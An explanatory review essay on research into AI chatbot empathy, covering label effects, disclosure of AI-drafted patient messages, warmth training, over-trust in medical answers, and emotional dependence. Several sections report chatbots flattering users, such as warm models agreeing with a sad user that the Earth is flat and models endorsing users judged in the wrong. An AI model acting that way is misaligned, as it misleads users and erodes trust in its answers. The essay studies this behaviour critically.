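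Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, measured the effect of the label alone. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, AI wrote every reply and only the stated source changed. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them, and also reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the AI label made almost no difference to how people rated replies that showed understanding, but it lowered ratings of replies that expressed shared feeling or a wish to help. Much like the philosophers, readers seem to accept that a machine can understand them but doubt that it can care.

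Not every experiment finds a clear penalty for labeling advice as AI-written. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), people rated advice to a friend facing a breakup. GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice for recognizing emotions and for wanting to help, but not for sharing the friend's feelings. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no significant effect. Still, all eight average ratings were 0.04 to 0.22 points lower under the AI label than under the human one, so a small penalty is quite possible. The researchers had also picked the GPT-4 texts that sounded most human, which may have led some readers to doubt the AI label.

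Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) review this literature in *AI-Generated Empathy*. The team includes Perry and Inzlicht, who had been on opposite sides. The review describes two opposing effects, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* calls the AI advantage and the AI penalty. The wording of AI replies raises their ratings, and knowing that AI wrote them lowers the ratings. An openly labeled chatbot is rated above a person only when the advantage is larger than the penalty. In the crisis-line experiment, the advantage was 0.83 points and the penalty was 0.45, a net advantage of 0.38. Yin and colleagues found the two about equal. Ruben and colleagues, who reused the 2023 replies, found that the advantage was clearly larger.

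The penalty could be larger for recipients than for third-party raters, since third-party raters still rated the chatbot higher but the recipients in Yin and colleagues' study did not. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Choosing a person anyway

Ong and colleagues also describe the paradox that people still prefer human empathy even when they rate AI empathy more highly. The clearest evidence comes from *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026). In three of its four studies, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked a card from either a "HUMAN" deck or an "AI" deck and got a reply that really came from that source. In the fourth study, participants described six experiences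 of their own, chose a source for each, and later received replies to up to two of them.

| Study | Who wrote the human replies | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (152 people) | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 (196 people) | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 (195 people) | Crisis responders and selected laypeople | 62.1% | 0.18 |
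| 4 (148 people) | Strangers replying to the participant's own experience | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The preference for people is consistent but mild, since participants with no preference would choose a person 50% of the time. In the fourth study, 48% of participants mostly chose a person, 26% mostly chose AI, and the rest split their choices evenly. AI's lead in the ratings shrank considerably when the human replies were better or more personal. People rated only replies from the source they had picked, so those who chose AI for a given problem may already have been inclined to like its answer.

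This may not be a paradox, because the ratings describe the reply, while the choice is about whom to hear from. Someone can sensibly prefer a clumsy letter from a person to a graceful one from a machine. Some participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues chose to wait just so that a person would read about their experience, even though they would get no reply, and better wording from a chatbot cannot satisfy that wish.

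Wenger and colleagues also tested Perry's argument about effort. Replies that seemed to have taken more effort got higher empathy ratings, as Perry's view implies. But in all four studies, people thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones. Wenger and colleagues suspect that some participants answered as if the AI were a person. If readers do see effort in a reply that took none, Perry's objection would become that simulated empathy works partly because people misread it. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that most AI replies follow one template, so a warm reply from a chatbot is poor evidence that the recipient matters to anyone.

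But people may sometimes be better off with a listener that doesn't seem to feel. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, ran six studies with 3,341 US adults on minor upsets such as rude remarks. People who received support from AI were less afraid of being judged than those who received it from a person, and this improved their well-being. In two of the studies, which used simulated encounters, believing the support came from AI was enough to have this effect. People also expected little empathy from AI, so it exceeded their expectations more easily, and they then judged its support more effective.

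An AI label can therefore make a reply seem less empathic and still leave the reader feeling better. Some patients may also say more to a machine because they don't expect it to judge them, which complicates the claim that patients open up to an emotionally attuned doctor. Inzlicht and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people disclose more to virtual agents for this reason. Raveendhran and Foulk measured only what people reported immediately after a brief exchange, and they warn that the results may not extend to serious distress. The benefit of low expectations may fade as people get used to warm chatbots.

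### What it costs to tell patients

An AI label lowers ratings, so a clinic that uses AI to draft its messages has a reason not to disclose it. Reis and colleagues tested medical advice under three labels in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024). In their first study, people rated advice labeled "human" as more empathic than advice labeled "AI", with a standardized mean difference of 0.27. Under the formula used earlier for pooled results, the human label has about a 58% chance of getting the higher rating. Advice labeled "human + AI" did no better than advice labeled "AI", which is a problem for clinics because the combined label describes an AI draft checked by a doctor. Both AI labels also made the advice seem less reliable.

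Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina for *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. Participants read replies to three invented patient messages: a refill request, a question about a side effect, and a question about a scan that might show cancer. Physicians wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which physicians checked for accuracy. Some replies came with a note naming a human or an AI as the author, sometimes falsely, and others had no note.

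People rated the AI drafts higher than the human drafts, by 0.30 points out of 5 for satisfaction and 0.43 for feeling cared for. A note saying that AI wrote the reply lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a note saying that a human wrote it, and by 0.09 compared with no note. The share of satisfied readers was 78% with the AI note, 81% with no note and 82% with the human note. The drop in satisfaction was no greater for the message about a possible cancer than for the one about a refill.

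Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the note's effect depended on who wrote the reply, so the two effects can be added. An AI draft with an honest note should score about 0.2 points higher for satisfaction than a physician's own message with no note (0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21). On these figures, the note removes less than a third of the AI draft's gain. But the messages were hypothetical, and the respondents were volunteers, most of them college graduates. The drop in satisfaction could be larger for a patient waiting to hear from a doctor they have known for years.

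Omitting the note can also mislead patients. Satisfaction was about the same with no note as with a human one, and Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients assume a human author unless told otherwise. If so, omitting the note keeps satisfaction higher by leaving a false belief in place. That may not last, because Rubin and colleagues found that merely suspecting AI help lowered people's ratings of replies labeled as human. As AI drafts become common, patients may start to suspect every unlabeled message, including those their doctors wrote themselves.

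In a follow-up survey, Cavalier and colleagues asked respondents to rank five ways of disclosing AI use. The most popular, which a third of them ranked first, named Dr. T. as the writer and added "with the support of automated tools". Duke is adopting this wording. It partly addresses the concern about responsibility because it names someone who can answer for the advice. But it is honest only if Dr. T. has really worked on the message. An AI draft that the doctor sends unread would be another message falsely labeled as human-written.

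## Can empathetic chatbots make users dependent or too trusting?

Even an honestly labeled chatbot could harm its users. They might believe a wrong answer because it is kindly worded. They might also become emotionally dependent, relying on the chatbot so heavily for comfort that they are distressed without it or lose touch with other support. Either harm can occur without the other. A single answer about a rash can mislead someone, and a person who chats every night can become dependent even if every reply is accurate. A short experiment can test for misplaced trust, but dependence takes weeks or months to develop.

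### From high ratings to heavy use

The usual explanation for both harms is that people give high ratings to replies that validate them, and developers train models to produce highly rated replies, so the models learn to validate users. Some of this validation is sycophancy, meaning that the model agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy. Users keep coming back because they enjoy the validation and the chatbot is available at any hour.

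There is good evidence that people prefer replies that take their side. In three experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people rated such replies 9% to 15% higher for quality than replies that did not. The evidence that training on these preferences makes models more flattering is less direct. Earlier research found that tuning models to human preferences can make them seem more helpful while making them less accurate. Cheng and colleagues think that training for user satisfaction has probably already made models more flattering, but they did not test this. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 because of sycophancy, which shows that a developer's choices can make the problem worse, but not that empathy ratings were the cause. People also say they would return to a chatbot that agrees with them,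 but the experiments did not track whether they did.

This chain of reasoning also overlooks that a reply can validate a feeling ("that sounds frightening") without endorsing a belief or an action ("you were right to shout at her"). High empathy ratings would lead to sycophancy only if models that learn to validate feelings also learn to endorse users' beliefs and actions.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

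In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how warmth affects chatbots' answers. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly and told GPT-4o to make the chatbot's 3,667 replies warmer, with more empathy and validating language, without changing the meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

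The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The researchers also repeated the questions with an added sentence about the user's feelings, a wrong belief, or both.

| What the user's message added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
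|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion (average of sadness, anger and happiness) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user mentions feeling down and suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. The paper's abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 points, but of these averages, only those for messages expressing sadness or a wrong belief reach 10. Still, it is concerning that the increase is larger for sadness than for any other emotion, because sad users are the most likely to want a warm reply.

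The researchers ruled out several other explanations. When they rewrote the same conversations in a cold style and trained three of the models on them, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so extra training alone was not enough to cause the warm models' errors. Warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which did worse on the knowledge test. The warm models gave shorter replies, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

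The training examples for warmth included validating language, however, so they may have taught the models to agree as well as to sympathize. Examples with more sympathy and less validation might reduce accuracy less. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though they don't know whether this would preserve accuracy. The five models date from 2024, and companies may use more sophisticated training. The results show that warmth can make a model less accurate, but not how often this happens in today's chatbots.

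### Do readers notice the mistakes?

Extra errors do less harm if people spot them. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health platform, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the AI answers, and 44% of the answers fell into the low-accuracy group. In one experiment, 96 laypeople each read ten questions with answers from a mix of sources, without knowing who had written the answers.

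| Readers' judgment | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the answer was valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Easy to understand (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Readers trusted the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers. Only one of the small differences in the inaccurate answers' favor, ease of understanding, was statistically significant. In another experiment, labeling an inaccurate answer as a doctor's rather than an AI's did not significantly change how much people trusted it, so telling readers that an answer came from an AI may not make them more cautious.

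"Inaccurate" is a little strong for some of these answers, because an answer counted as low-accuracy if three of the four physicians marked its accuracy "Maybe", even if none marked it "No". The participants were also imagining themselves as patients, and someone with a real symptom might check the answer more carefully.

The experiment also didn't test warmth. The AI's and doctors' answers were similar in length, averaging 40 to 47 words, and used similarly positive language. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed". GPT-3's reply expresses no sympathy, but its cautious tone could be mistaken for expertise.

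People can therefore over-trust a chatbot that shows no empathy, perhaps because its answers are easy to follow. Ibrahim and colleagues showed that warm models make more mistakes, and Shekar and colleagues showed that readers often miss mistakes. Neither team tested whether a warmer tone makes the same wrong answer more convincing.

### Taking the user's side

Cheng and colleagues came closer to that test by studying advice about personal conflicts, where there is usually no correct answer to look up. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Some cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

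The paper's headline result is that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This seems to be the average of three results that measure different things. On ordinary advice questions, the models' endorsement rate was 48% higher than the human rate. The models endorsed 51% of the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero because the researchers had chosen posts that the forum had condemned. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, but there was no human rate for comparison. The models clearly endorse too much, but 49% is a poor measure of how much more often they do so than people.

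The experiments then tested how this affects users. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. One version of the model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat them as the opposite, according to an earlier version of the paper, also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). On seven-point scales, people who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions.

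These differences are between two extremes. No group talked to a neutral chatbot or to nobody, so some of the gap may come from the critical version making people more apologetic than they would have been. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as agreement. The essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* by benmtappin argues that the harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. That is a serious problem for the claim that sycophantic chatbots leave people worse off. Without the chatbot, a user might have complained to a loyal friend and heard much the same thing, or slept on it and apologized.

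Another of the experiments tested warmth and agreement separately. The researchers gave 804 people an imaginary conflict and a reply that either supported or criticized them, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Agreement had large effects on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends. The warm style had no significant effect on either, so a gentle reply that tells someone to apologize is apparently no less useful than a neutral one.

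This fits with the warmth-training study. A warm tone did not distort people's judgment, but training a model to be warm can change what it tells them. Developers could try to keep the warm tone while removing the undeserved agreement, although users may prefer the agreement.

In a further experiment, researchers told some people that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted replies labeled as AI-written less, as in earlier research on labels, but were influenced just as much when those replies agreed with them. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers mainly to how likely people said they were to return, which was 13% higher with the agreeable model. Being more willing to return is much milder than being distressed without the model.

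### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, working with OpenAI, published the best-known trial of dependence in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for 28 days by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, which includes compulsive use.

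People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but they tended to be less emotionally dependent. This fits poorly with the simple worry that a chatbot's sympathy makes users dependent, because personal conversations give it the most occasion to sympathize. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that voice users had better emotional well-being than text users after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. The adjustment makes this result harder to interpret, because being assigned voice or text may itself have affected how long people talked. The adjusted comparison is therefore no longer purely randomized.

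The trial's most worrying result is that the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence and felt less socially connected. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a voice or topic but did not assign how much they used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show that heavy use caused these problems. People who were already lonely may have talked to it more.

No condition isolated empathy either. The engaging and neutral voices came closest, but they differed in their whole manner of speaking. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, published in June 2026, describes a more direct comparison between empathetic and non-empathetic versions of the same exercise coach. In a pilot, participants set an exercise goal, then pretended that two days had passed and that they had missed it. The researchers expected the versions to differ most clearly when someone admitted a failure.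 But the study is about exercise rather than dependence, and a chatbot that helps someone get back to running after a bad week could be encouraging a healthy kind of reliance.

### Relief now, loneliness later

Raveendhran and Foulk found that chatbots can also help people feel better after minor upsets. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports a similar benefit from an app marketed as a "friend who always listens". Even an hour of relief is worth having for someone who is awake and upset in the middle of the night.

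Longer trials are less encouraging, though they don't show severe harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day trial that assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. With about 90 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

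Comparing a chatbot with a person sets a higher standard. In a University of British Columbia study, first-semester students became about 9% less lonely after texting a randomly chosen fellow student, a stranger with no special training, every day for two weeks. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, this worked better than talking to a chatbot. Pairing up new students may be better for them than a more empathetic chatbot, but someone who is housebound may not have that choice.

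Short-term relief could still lead to long-term dependence. Suppose a lonely person feels better after talking to a chatbot one evening. The next time they feel lonely, they are more likely to open the app than to call a friend. If this continues, their friendships weaken and they have more lonely evenings, even though every conversation helped. A study that measures mood after each chat would find a benefit but could miss an increase in loneliness over a year.

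In a survey described by PsyPost, between 26% and 30% of participants used chatbots socially at any one time. Participants who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and those who increased their use then tended to report more isolation at the next survey. This order is consistent with isolation and chatbot use reinforcing each other, but something else, such as worsening depression, could drive both.

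Companion chatbots seem to help and harm some users at the same time. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research by Liu and colleagues, who identified a group of "satisfied dependents" who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. It also describes Replika users who felt intense loss when the company changed the product or ended the relationship.

In the conversation logs studied in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), users expressed dependence after they had disclosed problems and received support. One was sad to be venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". The support may have deepened that person's reliance, but they seem to have lacked anyone else to talk to before that, and taking the chatbot away would not fix this.

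### Finding the users at risk

OpenAI can check far more conversations for signs of emotional reliance than any trial could include. Phang and colleagues used a language model to scan more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without people reading them. The model first checked each conversation for broad signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use or dependence. If it found any, it looked for specific behavior, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. OpenAI published the prompts, so other companies can run similar checks.

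The analysis compared heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of other voice users. Most conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority of each group considered ChatGPT a friend. Heavy users were only slightly more likely to do so, or to be distressed by changes in its voice or personality. The survey may have missed some of the most attached users because it was voluntary and appeared only on the website, although voice mode had launched on phones.

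An average across all users could therefore hide serious dependence in a few. The scans can help a company find those few, but they can't establish whether the chatbot is harming them. The researchers checked the system against only a small set of internal examples. Also, a message about having no friends could come from someone the chatbot is isolating or from someone it is helping through a bad month.

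Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require sycophancy tests before a model is released, because companies have little reason to remove something users like. Such tests could measure how often a model endorses bad behavior. They would be less useful for detecting dependence, which can develop even with a chatbot that never flatters, because it is always available.
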